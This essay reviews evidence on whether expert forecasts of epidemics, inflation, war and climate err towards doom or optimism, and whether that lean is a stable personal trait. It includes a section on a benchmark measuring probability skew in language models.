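The experts also gave ranges that were too narrow. They thought each range had a 75% chance of containing the answer, but the ranges contained it only 36% to 57% of the time, depending on the question. Recchia and colleagues regard narrow ranges as the common fault in forecasts of Ebola and COVID-19, since the outcomes of the two outbreaks fell on opposite sides of the forecasts.

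The CDC team, the American panel and the British sample were three separate groups, so these results don't show that the same epidemiologists were too doomy about Ebola and too optimistic about COVID-19. McAndrew and Reich named the experts who answered at least two surveys, so someone could look for earlier Ebola modellers among them, but they kept individual answers anonymous.

Like modellers, health workers and the public underestimated the COVID-19 pandemic. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a British survey from March 2020 in which both groups expected the pandemic to be smaller and shorter than it was, although the health workers came closer.

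### Inflation in 2021 and recession in 2023

Economics offers a much better test because the same panel forecast both events. Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveys a few dozen professional forecasters, mostly economists at banks, consultancies and universities. They forecast growth, unemployment and inflation, and estimate the chance that the economy will shrink in each of the coming quarters. Because these are forecasts rather than scenarios, the panelists have to account for what they expect the government and the central bank to do.

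The Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2021 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021) reported a median forecast of 2.2% consumer price inflation for both 2021 and 2022. Three months later, the *Second Quarter 2021 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021) showed a median of 3.0% for 2021 but only 2.3% for 2022, so the panel expected the rise to be brief. Inflation turned out to be about 6.7% in 2021 and 7.1% in 2022, measured from fourth quarter to fourth quarter.

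Other forecasters also underestimated inflation. In May 2021, a National Association for Business Economics panel of 49 forecasters expected inflation to moderate by the end of the year (NABE 2021), but it rose.

In late 2022, the forecasters surveyed by the Philadelphia Fed were worried about a recession. The bank's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) gives their average probability of a contraction for each quarter of 2023 as 47.2%, 49.4%, 46.1% and 43.5%. The economy grew in all four quarters. Their median forecast for the year's growth was 0.7%, and actual growth was 2.5%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP and the Economy* (2024).

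| Forecast for the United States | Survey | Forecast | Result | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 2021 | Early 2021 | 2.2% | 6.7% | Too optimistic |
| Inflation, 2022 | Early 2021 | 2.2% | 7.1% | Too optimistic |
| Growth, 2022 | Early 2021 | 3.7% | 1.9% | Too optimistic |
| Unemployment, 2022 | Early 2021 | 4.8% | 3.6% | Too doomy |
| Growth, 2023 | Late 2022 | 0.7% | 2.5% | Too doomy |
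| Unemployment, 2023 | Late 2022 | 4.2% | 3.6% | Too doomy |
| Chance of contraction, average quarter of 2023 | Late 2022 | 47% | 0 of 4 | Too doomy |

In early 2021, the panel was too optimistic about inflation and too pessimistic about unemployment on the same questionnaire, so it made errors in both directions without a change in mood.

It is less clear how many individual forecasters made both errors. The bank thanks most of its forecasters by name, and 33 of the 45 entries in the spring 2021 list appear again in late 2022. But the lists cover "recent surveys," so a person on both may have missed one of the two rounds. The medians don't settle it either, because the forecasters who predicted inflation of 2.2% or less for 2021 (at least half the panel) could in principle be different from those who predicted growth of 0.7% or less for 2023 (also at least half). But to avoid the first error,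 a forecaster in early 2021 would have had to predict inflation above 6%, so most of those who stayed on the panel probably made it. The bank also publishes individual answers under anonymous identification numbers, so a researcher could count the people who made both errors.

The evidence that the panel was too doomy about 2023 is weaker than that winter's headlines would suggest. The panel's median growth forecasts were positive for every quarter, though barely for the first half. It expected stagnation with a serious risk of something worse. If its four quarterly probabilities of contraction were right and the quarters were independent, there was an 8% chance of no contraction. But contractions tend to come in consecutive quarters. If a single recession would have shrunk the economy in all four, the chance of avoiding it was close to 50%, so we can't conclude much from the fact that it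 didn't happen.

A smaller panel, the Philadelphia Fed's *Livingston Survey* (2022), was more clearly wrong. Its 16 participants expected the US economy to shrink at an annual rate of 1.0% in the second half of 2023, but it grew at annual rates of 4.9% in the third quarter and 3.4% in the fourth.

Economists answering the same survey question were too relaxed about contractions in 2022, though they were too worried about them in 2023. In spring 2021 the larger panel gave a 12.1% chance of a contraction in the first quarter of 2022 and a 13.3% chance of one in the second. Official figures first showed the economy shrinking in both quarters, although later revisions turned the second fall into a small rise.

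### Economists usually miss recessions

The false alarm of 2023 was unusual. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, by An, Jalles and Loungani, examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports that the private-sector consensus predicted only five of the 153 recessions in that period by April of the year before they occurred. Official forecasts were almost identical, and both underestimated the depth of a recession until the year was nearly over.

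Morningstar's *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?* finds a similar pattern in the United States. The economists' recession calls matched a real recession eight times and were false alarms only twice, in 1988 and 2022. Most of the correct calls came after the recession had started.

The low count of five out of 153 is partly a result of forecasters reporting a single number. Suppose an economist correctly believes that there is a 20% chance of recession every year. Growth is always the most likely outcome, so the economist's central forecast would miss every recession even though the 20% estimate is perfectly calibrated. An economist who thinks recessions are impossible would miss just as many. The Philadelphia survey is more useful here because its respondents give a probability.

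An, Jalles and Loungani also found that forecasters miss strong booms. That fits compression towards the average better than it fits optimism.

Campbell and Moore's *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024) covers the Philadelphia panel's whole history, with 16,559 forecasts since 1968. Each economist in the survey assigns probabilities totaling 100% to ranges of possible outcomes, such as growth of 1% to 2%. On average, the forecasters were 53% confident in their accuracy and were correct 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times (2024). When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

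The forecasts did not lean much toward optimism or pessimism, however. Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) reports that the study found little evidence of optimistic bias. People would therefore gain little from correcting every economic forecast by a standard amount for optimism or pessimism, but they would gain a lot from widening every forecast's range.

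An average error near zero can still combine different mistakes, such as forecasting too little inflation in one year and too little growth in another. A 2024 post on Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed research blog, reported that forecasters in this survey misjudged their own uncertainty in forecasts more than a year ahead, but not in shorter-range ones. The early 2021 forecast for 2022 inflation was one of the longer-range forecasts.

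### The invasion of Ukraine and the defence of Kyiv

Throughout the winter of 2021–22, American officials warned that Russia might invade Ukraine, and on 18 February 2022 President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. Many European officials were doubtful. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would be monstrously costly and that Russia had other options. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the invasion began on 24 February.

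US officials made the opposite error about how the war would go. In early February General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, reportedly told members of Congress in closed briefings that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale invasion. Ukrainian forces held the city, and Russian troops had left the surrounding region by early April. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been "a bad assessment."

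Like the CDC's Ebola projection, Milley's estimate was conditional, but its condition, a full-scale invasion, occurred, so comparing the estimate with the outcome is fair. The comparison is harder because "could fall" might mean a 20% chance or an 80% chance.

American intelligence correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine but overestimated how easily it would take Kyiv. French intelligence doubted that Russia would invade, partly because it correctly judged how hard an invasion would be. Anyone who expected an easy Russian victory had more reason to expect an attack, so someone who trusted the service that predicted the invasion would have got the worse forecast of the battle.

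The expectation of a quick Russian victory was also too doomy about the fate of Kyiv but much too optimistic about the human cost of the war. The same reported briefing forecast 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian military deaths. By early 2025, President Zelensky had acknowledged more than 45,000 Ukrainian military deaths, and journalists had confirmed more than 90,000 Russian ones by name.

All of this is weaker evidence than the surveys because it covers only one invasion, hardly any of the officials published a probability, and some of what they said beforehand is known only from leaks or their later admissions.

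### Emissions, temperature and sea level

Climate projections depend on how much greenhouse gas people will emit. Climate scientists don't try to predict this, so they run their models on several emissions pathways. RCP8.5, the highest pathway in the set researchers used through the 2010s, leads to roughly 5°C of warming by 2100. It had no assigned probability, but many researchers and journalists treated it as a forecast by calling it "business as usual."

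The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in 2020 that it had become misleading to call the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 "business as usual". The scenario required about a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, while existing policies pointed to about 3°C of warming. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that year that total emissions since 2005 were within about 1% of RCP8.5. Both points can be true because emissions scenarios hardly differ in their first 15 years, and most of the extra coal use in RCP8.5 comes later. RCP8.5 now looks too doomy as a description of 2100, but the outcome won't be known for decades.

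Researchers can test whether a temperature projection missed because of its physics or because of the greenhouse gas levels it assumed. Hausfather and another group of colleagues checked 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007, and ten were consistent with the warming that followed. When the researchers replaced each projection's assumed greenhouse gases with what had actually accumulated, the number rose to 14. Some projections therefore had sound physics but wrong assumptions about human behaviour. James Hansen's 1988 projection, for example, overestimated warming mainly because it assumed too much pollution. Nobody has separated the two sources of error as cleanly for the Ebola projections.

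Sea level has tended to rise faster than projected. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues reported in 2012 that satellites had measured a rise of 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, against a best estimate of 2.0 from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. In 2025, Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues found a smaller gap for the IPCC's mid-1990s projection, which had implied a rise of about 8 centimetres over the next 30 years. The actual rise was about 9. The total was close partly by luck, because the projection had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by about 2 centimetres.

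Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama," meaning they prefer cautious statements to alarming ones. One of the clearest cases is the IPCC's 2007 report. Its projected range for sea-level rise left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because the models couldn't represent it. The report said so, but many readers saw only the range. The record heat of 2023 also fits the argument. Gavin Schmidt, who directs a NASA climate institute, wrote in 2024 that the year's temperature had exceeded scientists' forecasts by about 0.2°C.

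The temperature record as a whole doesn't fit the "least drama" pattern, since the projections show no strong bias in either direction. Some of the newest models don't fit it either, because they project too much warming. Hausfather and colleagues warned about these models in 2022 and noted that the IPCC had already had to give them less weight. "Least drama" fairly describes how some scientists handled ice sheets, but it shouldn't be used to correct everything climate scientists say.

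Different experts produced the high-emission pathway and the sea-level estimates. Energy and land-use modellers build emissions pathways, while oceanographers and glaciologists estimate sea-level rise, so it is a stretch to treat them as one profession that erred in both directions.

### Political scientists who lean one way

Expert forecasts about American democracy have leaned towards pessimism rather than showing the mixed pattern. Bright Line Watch has asked political scientists over several years for the probabilities of specific events, such as deadly violence over election results. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little coded 73 of 82 such events as unambiguously bad for democracy and compared the forecasts for 69 of those 73 with what happened. Both the experts as a whole and the most accurate group among them leaned towards pessimism.

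Bright Line Watch's results are more useful than any single famous miss because they include stated probabilities for dozens of events. But if most of those events are rare, a general tendency to give probabilities too close to 50% could produce the same overestimates. The questions also come from one domain, so the results would not show whether the same political scientists are too optimistic about wars or recessions.

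### The records compared

In the table, "strong" evidence means a numerical forecast with a clear outcome, or a large set of such forecasts. Each strong case from Britain and the United States covers only one epidemic or one burst of inflation.

| Case | Direction | Size of error | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola in Liberia, December 2014 (scenario) | Too doomy | 28 times the reported cases | Weak, because the condition failed |
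| Ebola in Sierra Leone, December 2014 (scenario) | Too optimistic | 19% below reported cases | Moderate |
| UK COVID-19 deaths, 2020 | Too optimistic | 60% too low | Strong |
| US COVID-19 deaths, 2020 | Too optimistic | About 25% to 55% too low | Moderate; the 90% ranges held |
| Worldwide COVID-19 death rate, UK experts | Too doomy | About twice the estimate | Weak; the outcome is itself an estimate |
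| US inflation, 2021 | Too optimistic | 4.5 points too low | Strong |
| US growth, 2023 | Too doomy | 1.8 points too low | Moderate |
| US contraction, 2023 | Too doomy | 47% average chance; none in four quarters | Weak |
| Recessions in 63 countries, 1992–2014 | Too optimistic | 5 of 153 predicted a year ahead | Moderate; no probabilities |
| Russian invasion of Ukraine, European doubts | Too optimistic | No figure given | Weak |
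| Fall of Kyiv, given an invasion | Too doomy | 72 hours; the city never fell | Moderate |
| Highest emissions pathway (scenario) | Probably too doomy | About 5°C against 3°C by 2100 | Moderate; unresolved |
| Global temperature, 17 projections | Little lean | 14 consistent after adjusting for emissions | Strong |
| Sea level since the 1990s | Too optimistic | 8 cm against 9 cm, or 2.0 mm a year against 3.2 | Moderate |
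| Bad events for US democracy | Too doomy | Varies by event | Moderate; may be compression |

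## Is leaning towards doom or optimism a stable trait of a person?

Most of the economists who stayed on the Philadelphia Fed's panel probably underestimated both inflation in 2021 and growth in 2023. When nearly everyone errs in the same direction, we learn more about the subject than about the forecasters. To call someone a pessimist, we need to know whether they were gloomier than others who answered the same questions, and whether they are also gloomier on other subjects.

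Psychologists have mostly studied whether overconfidence is a stable trait. Some people seem to be more overconfident than others in general, but their error on one task poorly predicts their error on the next. The few studies of pessimism about the world find that people are somewhat more consistent, though hardly any compare each person's forecasts with what happened.

### Person, domain and pairing

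Suppose three forecasters answer the same large set of questions about epidemics and finance, with these signed errors in percentage points:

| Forecaster | Epidemics | Finance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +18 | −6 | +6 |
| Ben | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Carl | −4 | −8 | −6 |
| Average | +8 | −8 | 0 |

Each error is the sum of four parts:

signed error = overall average + person effect + domain effect + pairing effect

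The overall average error here is zero. Ana's person effect is +6, because her average error is 6 points above that. The domain effect for epidemics is +8, because the group as a whole was 8 points too doomy about them. These add up to a predicted error of +14 for Ana on epidemics. Her actual error is +18, and the extra 4 points are the pairing effect (statisticians call it an interaction), which is specific to Ana on epidemics.

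Ana and Ben both have mixed errors, mostly because the whole group does. Without the domain effects, Ana is 10 points too doomy about epidemics and 2 points too doomy about finance, so she is gloomier than the others. Ben's errors shrink to +2 for epidemics and −2 for finance. Carl is too optimistic about both subjects, so his errors aren't mixed, but his pairing effects are the largest because he is 12 points more optimistic than the group about epidemics and average on finance. Across the table, the domain accounts for 60% of the variation (measured by squared effects), the person for 22.5% and the pairing for 17.5%.

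A forecaster's mix of too-doomy and too-optimistic errors is specific to that person only when it comes from the pairing effect, which is how a particular forecaster judges a particular subject. Domain effects don't have to come from any individual forecaster. Some prediction markets, for example, are well calibrated on some subjects and biased on others.

When everyone answers the same questions, the differences between their forecasts don't depend on the outcomes. Ana's average forecast on epidemics is 8 points higher than Ben's whether one epidemic happened or ten. Researchers can therefore estimate person and pairing effects before any question resolves, and they need the outcomes only to estimate domain effects. In the 2022 tournament, people with high estimates of one risk tended to have high estimates of the others, which is evidence of a person effect even though none of those catastrophes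 has happened.

Real answers also contain noise, because people give somewhat different numbers on different days. With only one number per cell in the table, researchers can't separate noise from pairing, so they have to ask the same people again.

Most studies report correlations instead of shares of variation. A correlation of 1 between two domains means people's errors in one perfectly predict their relative errors in the other, and 0 means they predict nothing. If errors vary about as much in both domains, the correlation is also the person effect's share of the variation between people. With a correlation of 0.12, the person effect accounts for 12%, and pairing and noise make up the rest. Someone 10 points doomier than their peers on one subject would then be about 1 point doomier on another, on average.

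### Baseball games, puzzles and body weights

In a 2025 study published in *Judgment and Decision Making*, psychologists tested how consistent people's overconfidence is across tasks. They had 381 baseball fans predict the winners of ten games, attempt ten visual puzzles from an intelligence test and guess the weights of ten people from photographs. A guess within 10 pounds counted as correct. After each task, participants estimated their own score, the average score of the other participants and how everyone's scores were spread between 0 and 10.

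The researchers calculated how much people overestimated their own score and overrated themselves against others, and how overprecise they were. Ten months later they repeated the study with 138 of the same people, who this time also identified blurred images. A separate group of 135 American football fans predicted games in two consecutive weeks.

| Form of overconfidence | Between tasks, 2023 | Between tasks, ten months later | Football, one week apart |
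|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimating one's score | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Overrating oneself against others | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overprecision | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

People who overestimated their baseball score tended slightly to overestimate their puzzle score (correlation 0.22) and their weight-guessing score (0.15), but the correlation between puzzles and weights was −0.01. People's results on the same measure and task were also only weakly to moderately stable over ten months, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.46. The correlation for narcissism over the same period was 0.73, and standard personality traits measured a week apart correlate at above 0.9.

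How much participants overestimated their scores depended more on the task than on the person. On average, they overestimated their weight-guessing score by 3.6 points out of 10 but slightly underestimated their puzzle score. The study's published means, spreads and correlations imply that differences between the tasks account for about a third of the variation in overestimation, and consistent differences between people for about 8%. The rest comes from how particular people responded to particular tasks, and from noise.

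In the repeat, people again overestimated their score on the weight guesses, by 3.6 points, and they underestimated their score on the blurred images by 3.2. Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024) introduced the blurred-image task in *Individual differences in overconfidence* and noted that most people, when asked, say they scored zero, although guessing alone would get five out of ten. Either task alone would give a misleading picture of how these participants generally rate themselves.

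The difficulty of a task can reverse the direction of almost everyone's errors. Moore and Healy found that people overestimate their scores on hard tasks but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. Because this reversal depends on the domain, it isn't evidence about anyone's character.

The overprecision result is the least clear, even though its correlation of 0.68 looks like strong evidence of a trait. The true spread of scores was the same for everyone, so the correlation only compares how wide people drew their distributions. Those distributions described other participants' scores, which people had little basis for judging. On average they were too wide, so the typical participant was underprecise. Overprecision also correlated more strongly between different tasks on the same day than between the same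 task a week apart. A lasting trait shouldn't produce that pattern, but it could come from how a person used the answer sliders on a particular day.

The researchers also doubted this measure, so they asked 242 people to express their certainty about a single estimate in four ways: a rating, a bet of up to a dollar, a range they were 90% sure of and a full probability distribution. The average correlation between the four was only 0.11. In a simulation of people with coherent beliefs and similarly noisy answers, it was 0.46. Among basketball fans predicting the first game of the 2023 NBA finals, it was 0.20. Since the four measures were so weakly correlated, a high correlation found using one of them may reflect the form of the question.

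The low correlations for overestimation may understate how stable it is. Each relied on a single estimate, and the fans predicted baseball games no better than chance, so the actual scores subtracted from their estimates mostly reflected luck. Their confidence, before any subtraction, was more consistent between tasks.

### Why other researchers find a trait

Earlier studies found correlations from nearly zero to about 0.5 between people's overconfidence on one task and on another. In 1997, Richard West and Keith Stanovich reported correlations of 0.07 to 0.24 between overconfidence on a general-knowledge quiz and on sliding pennies into a target. In 1999, Joshua Klayman and colleagues found correlations of around 0.5 across several quizzes.

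In *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999) tested whether a quiz could show how far to trust an eyewitness. Two people spoke to a class of psychology students. The students took a general-knowledge quiz and, some days later, answered questions about the speakers, such as the colour of a shirt. Overconfidence on the quiz correlated with overconfidence about the speakers at 0.34 among 117 students, and at 0.17 in a second experiment with 96. In the first experiment, confidence on the two sets of questions correlated at 0.33 but accuracy at only 0.09, so the students were mainly consistent in how sure they said they were.

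In *Does domain matter?*, Dentakos, Saoud and colleagues (2019) found more general consistency across four quite different tasks: general knowledge, financial calculations, probability calculations and recognising emotions. People who were less overconfident on one task tended to be less overconfident on the others, but their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones did not carry over between tasks. Cognitive ability also predicted who was overconfident, so the consistency may come from differences in ability, since someone who does badly on every task but reports average confidence will look overconfident on all of them.

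In 2024, two teams that disagreed about whether overconfidence is a trait designed a joint study to remove this problem. In *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, they gave 942 American adults new tasks on which performance was supposed to be random, so that nobody had a good reason to expect a high score. People who were confident on one task tended to be confident on the others, and the teams concluded that overconfidence "might be a trait." The psychologists behind the 2025 study took part in this collaboration, but they think the correlations were high partly because the joint study measured confidence the same way on each task.

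The newest evidence favours a stable trait. In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) report a "core overconfidence" that all three forms of overconfidence share. It is stable over short and long periods, and it remains when the researchers minimise the correlations in people's accuracy across tasks. They accept that correlations between individual measures tend to be modest, but they use methods from personality psychology to combine many measures.

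Both sides can be right about their data, because an average over many weakly related tasks can be very reliable. If tasks correlate at 0.12, a person's average over 20 of them would correlate at about 0.73 with their average over another 20. The general tendency would then be real but would barely help to predict the person's error on any one task. Most forecasters have a record on only two or three subjects, so the weak correlation between single tasks matters more for them than the reliable average.

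### Confidence in oneself and gloom about the world

All of these studies measure how people rate their own performance or certainty, not how gloomy they are about the world. Binnendyk and Pennycook checked whether the two are related. People's estimates of their own score on the blurred images correlated at 0.08 with a standard optimism questionnaire and at 0.10 with a measure of wishful thinking, and neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero.

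People can be optimistic about their own lives and gloomy about everyone else's. *Public perceptions of health and economic impacts during COVID-19* covers surveys in the United States, Britain and Germany from 2020 to 2022, in which people rated the pandemic's effects on themselves as much less serious than its effects on their country or the world. Both ratings may be accurate, since most people survived a pandemic that killed a great many others. But we can't reliably infer someone's forecast for their country from how worried they are about themselves.

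The 2025 study included one small test of optimism about outside events. The researchers compared how often the football fans picked their favourite teams to win with how often those teams won. The correlation between the two weeks was 0.22, so fans' optimism about their favourite teams one week only weakly predicted their optimism the next.

Choukhmane and Earnest (2026), in *Correlated Beliefs and Lifecycle Behavior*, come closer to measuring a general outlook. In July 2025 they surveyed about 1,000 American adults on ten expectations, including returns on shares, house prices, inflation, wage growth, and their chances of losing their job and of living to 75. They surveyed 600 of them again six months later.

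If people differed only in how gloomy they were, one underlying factor would explain most of the pattern in their answers. Choukhmane and Earnest identified three, which together explained 53% of the variation. One covers returns on shares and houses, another covers interest rates and inflation, and the last covers wages, jobs and life expectancy. They then sorted respondents into three groups:

| Group | Share of respondents | Typical expectations |
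|---|---|---|
| General Pessimists | 37% | Negative in every domain |
| Human Capital Optimists | 42% | Good wages and jobs, low returns on assets |
| Asset Optimists | 21% | High returns on assets, moderate job prospects |

More than a third of people were gloomy about everything, which looks like a personal trait, but the rest had outlooks that varied by subject. The exact percentages don't mean much, because this sorting method splits any set of answers into as many groups as researchers ask for. Still, the groups matched people's scores on a psychological test of optimism that the researchers hadn't used in the sorting.

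These outlooks also lasted, with a raw correlation of 0.34 between the two surveys. Choukhmane and Earnest asked one question twice in the same session to estimate how much of the change was noise. Correcting for this noise raised the correlation to 0.58.

However, they measured expectations rather than errors. This hardly matters when comparing people's inflation forecasts, because everyone faces the same national figure, so someone who expects 3 points more than a neighbour also has a signed error 3 points higher. But it matters a great deal for the chance of losing one's job, because that risk varies from person to person, and a gloomy employee of a failing company may be right.

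O'Doherty (2025), in *Essays in Consumer Heterogeneity and Expectations*, compared expectations with outcomes using three large consumer surveys from the United States and Europe. On average, households' expectations were too high for things they regard as bad, such as inflation and unemployment, and too low for things they regard as good. This is evidence against the idea that people are too pessimistic about some things and too optimistic about others, at least within economics and for households as a group. The professional economists on the Philadelphia Fed's panel, by contrast, showed little overall lean towards pessimism or optimism.

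Poorer households were the most pessimistic. Better-off households' inflation forecasts erred in the same direction, but by about half as much. O'Doherty also found suggestive evidence that people's forecast errors shrank after their income rose. If so, some of a person's apparent gloominess may be a response to their circumstances, and forecasts they made during a hard period would overstate how doomy they will be later.

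Averages for income groups can't show whether the same person is too doomy about both inflation and unemployment. Researchers have to score each person individually, as *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life* does for household finances. It compares what respondents to a British survey expected of their finances in the coming year with what happened, over as many as 12 rounds. Scoring the same people on several subjects would separate a person's general lean from their lean on a particular subject, but this paper covers only household finances.

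### Asking language models both sides of a question

Language models are easier to test for consistency than people, because researchers can put the same question to a model many times without it remembering its earlier answers. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, did this with 60 short scenarios, ten in each of six domains, such as business, health habits and public policy. They asked each model for the chance of success and, separately, for the chance of failure. Consistent answers add up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama call the deviation "skew":

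skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

In one scenario, a student has attended most classes before an exam but is less familiar with some topics. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. The second answer implies an 80% chance of passing, so the skew is 72 − 80 = −8. That counts as pessimistic, although GPT-5.4's average skew over all the scenarios was optimistic, at +10.0.

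Of 16 models from eight developers, 14 had a positive average, from +4.2 to +16.6. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), but the company's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. When a scenario stated the probability, every model repeated it correctly and the skew disappeared.

The model accounted for 35.3% of the variation in skew, the scenario for 24.2% and the domain for only 3.7%. In an alternative analysis in the paper's appendix, the model accounted for 38.6% and the domain for 1.4%. Neither analysis includes a separate term for the pairing of model and domain, so any effect of that pairing is part of the unexplained variation.

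The paper gives averages by domain for six of the models, enough for a rough split of the variation. Across those 36 averages, differences between models account for about 87% of the variation, differences between domains for 6%, and specific pairings of model and domain, together with noise, for 7%. The model's share is larger here partly because each figure averages ten scenarios. Only Haiku 4.5 changed sign, with −0.7 on academic scenarios and at least +6.5 in every other domain. On this measure, models are far more consistent across domains than people were in the 2025 study.

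But the measure doesn't show which way a model leans. The formula equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two answers doesn't change the score. A model that gave the student a 20% chance of passing and a 72% chance of failing would also score −8, even though its forecast is much more pessimistic. If the true chance of success were 60%, a model that gave 80% for success and 20% for failure would be 20 points too optimistic but still score zero.

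Cho and Koshiyama partly recognise this, describing GPT-5.4-mini's positive score as inflation of both probabilities rather than directional optimism. The benchmark mainly shows that each model answers opposite questions in a consistent way, much as the people in the 2025 study were consistent in how wide they drew their distributions.

The scenarios have no known answers, so nobody can calculate a signed error to use instead of the skew. They are also about exams, exercise routines and online shops, and a model's habits in these areas may not extend to pandemics or wars. Cho and Koshiyama didn't put the questions to people, so we don't know whether a skew of +10 is unusual.

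Whether a model's skew is positive or negative also depends on the kind of question. In a smaller trial with seven models, Cho and Koshiyama asked how strongly each model would recommend acting or not acting, and six had a negative skew of between 13 and 70 points. When the researchers asked about the importance of opportunities and risks, all seven had a positive skew.

Training can also change a model's skew. Cho and Koshiyama compared versions of the same models before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Skew fell by 6 to 16 points in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four from Meta's Llama family. A developer can therefore change a model's skew from one version to the next, so the old version's track record may not apply to the new one.

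## Why would errors point one way on one crisis and the other way on another?

The baseball fans overestimated their weight-guessing scores and slightly underestimated their puzzle scores, though their temperament was the same in both tasks. Forecasts of crises can also err in both directions, because several ordinary habits push estimates up in some circumstances and down in others. Forecasters may keep their numbers too close to the middle, assume that a trend will continue, or misjudge how hard people will work to prevent a disaster. When people compare their own risk with everyone else's, they may also think mainly about themselves.

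### Rare dangers too high, common ones too low

Compression alone can produce both errors. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues found a large example in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), when they asked people how many Americans died each year from each of 40 causes. For scale, they told one group that road accidents killed 50,000 people a year and another that electrocution killed 1,000. The table shows each group's average estimates (geometric means, which limit the effect of a few enormous answers).

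| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Group told about road accidents | Group told about electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Infectious hepatitis | 677 | 907 | 328 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but the first group's estimates for the two differed by a factor of only 68. That group was too doomy about most causes with fewer than about 800 deaths a year and too optimistic about most of those with more. The other group's errors changed direction at around 250 deaths a year, though less clearly. Hepatitis deaths fell between those two figures, and the first group overestimated them while the other underestimated them, apparently because the groups had started from different examples.

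Lichtenstein and colleagues also thought that people overestimated dramatic deaths, such as homicides and tornadoes, and underestimated quiet ones, such as diabetes and asthma. They suspected that news coverage was partly responsible, since the local paper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, even though suicides were more common. Such a bias would be a separate reason for mixed errors, because it would make people too doomy about vivid crises, whether rare or common.

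That explanation has not held up well. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the original data along with similar studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media gave dramatic deaths too much attention in all three countries, but people reliably overestimated them only in the original study. This result doesn't count against the rare-and-common pattern, because Pachur compared how people ranked the causes, and compression leaves a ranking unchanged.

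Random error can look like compression. An estimate for an event with a 2% chance can be too high by up to 98 percentage points but too low by at most 2. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) explains that even random errors therefore pull the average estimate towards the middle of the scale.

Random error can also look like overprecision. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and found that the same answers could make people look too sure or not sure enough, depending on how the answers were analysed. They reproduced both results with a model in which people judge correctly but report their judgements with random error.

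Suppose there are 300 possible crises, of which 100 have a 10% chance of happening, 100 have a 50% chance and 100 have a 90% chance. A forecaster knows the right figure for each crisis and states it 80% of the time, but mistakenly states each of the other two figures 10% of the time.

| Figure | Average forecast when this is the true chance | Share that happen when this is the forecast |
|---|---|---|
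| 10% | 22% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 78% | 78% |

In the middle column, crises with a 10% chance get an average forecast of 22%, so the forecaster looks too doomy about rare crises. The same person looks too optimistic in the right-hand column, because 22% of the crises they rated at 10% happen. A critic who sorts the record into rare and common crises will find compression, while one who collects the forecaster's most reassuring statements will find complacency. Both are describing the same 300 forecasts, whose overall signed error is zero.

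Harvey (1997) objected that researchers who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to mean something different by "overconfidence" than the psychologists who set out to explain it. The distinction matters because someone who misreports a sound judgement needs different help from someone whose judgement is distorted. Asking each person the same question many times would distinguish the two. The forecaster in the example would have a correct median answer for every crisis, because most of their answers are correct. Someone who habitually compresses their estimates would say about 22% each time. Lichtenstein and colleagues got essentially the same results when they used medians across people, so a few wild answers can't explain their findings.

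A forecaster whose probabilities are all pulled towards a single middle value should overestimate the chance of any rare event, whether it is an epidemic, an equally rare banking crisis or a piece of good luck. If someone overestimates only the epidemics, this pull towards the middle isn't the cause.

### Following a trend past its turning point

Many crises grow slowly, then quickly, and then subside. Anyone who projects the current rate of growth will be wrong in both directions over the course of one crisis. Suppose an epidemic produces these weekly numbers of new cases, starting at week 0:

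100, 110, 150, 300, 600, 1,200, 2,400, 3,600, 3,600, 2,400, 1,200

After week 10, cases settle at about 1,000 a week. Each forecast below repeats the latest weekly change for four more weeks.

| Forecast made in | Change on previous week | Forecast for four weeks later | Actual cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Up 10% | 161 | 1,200 | About 7 times too low |
| Week 6 | Doubled | 38,400 | 1,200 | 32 times too high |
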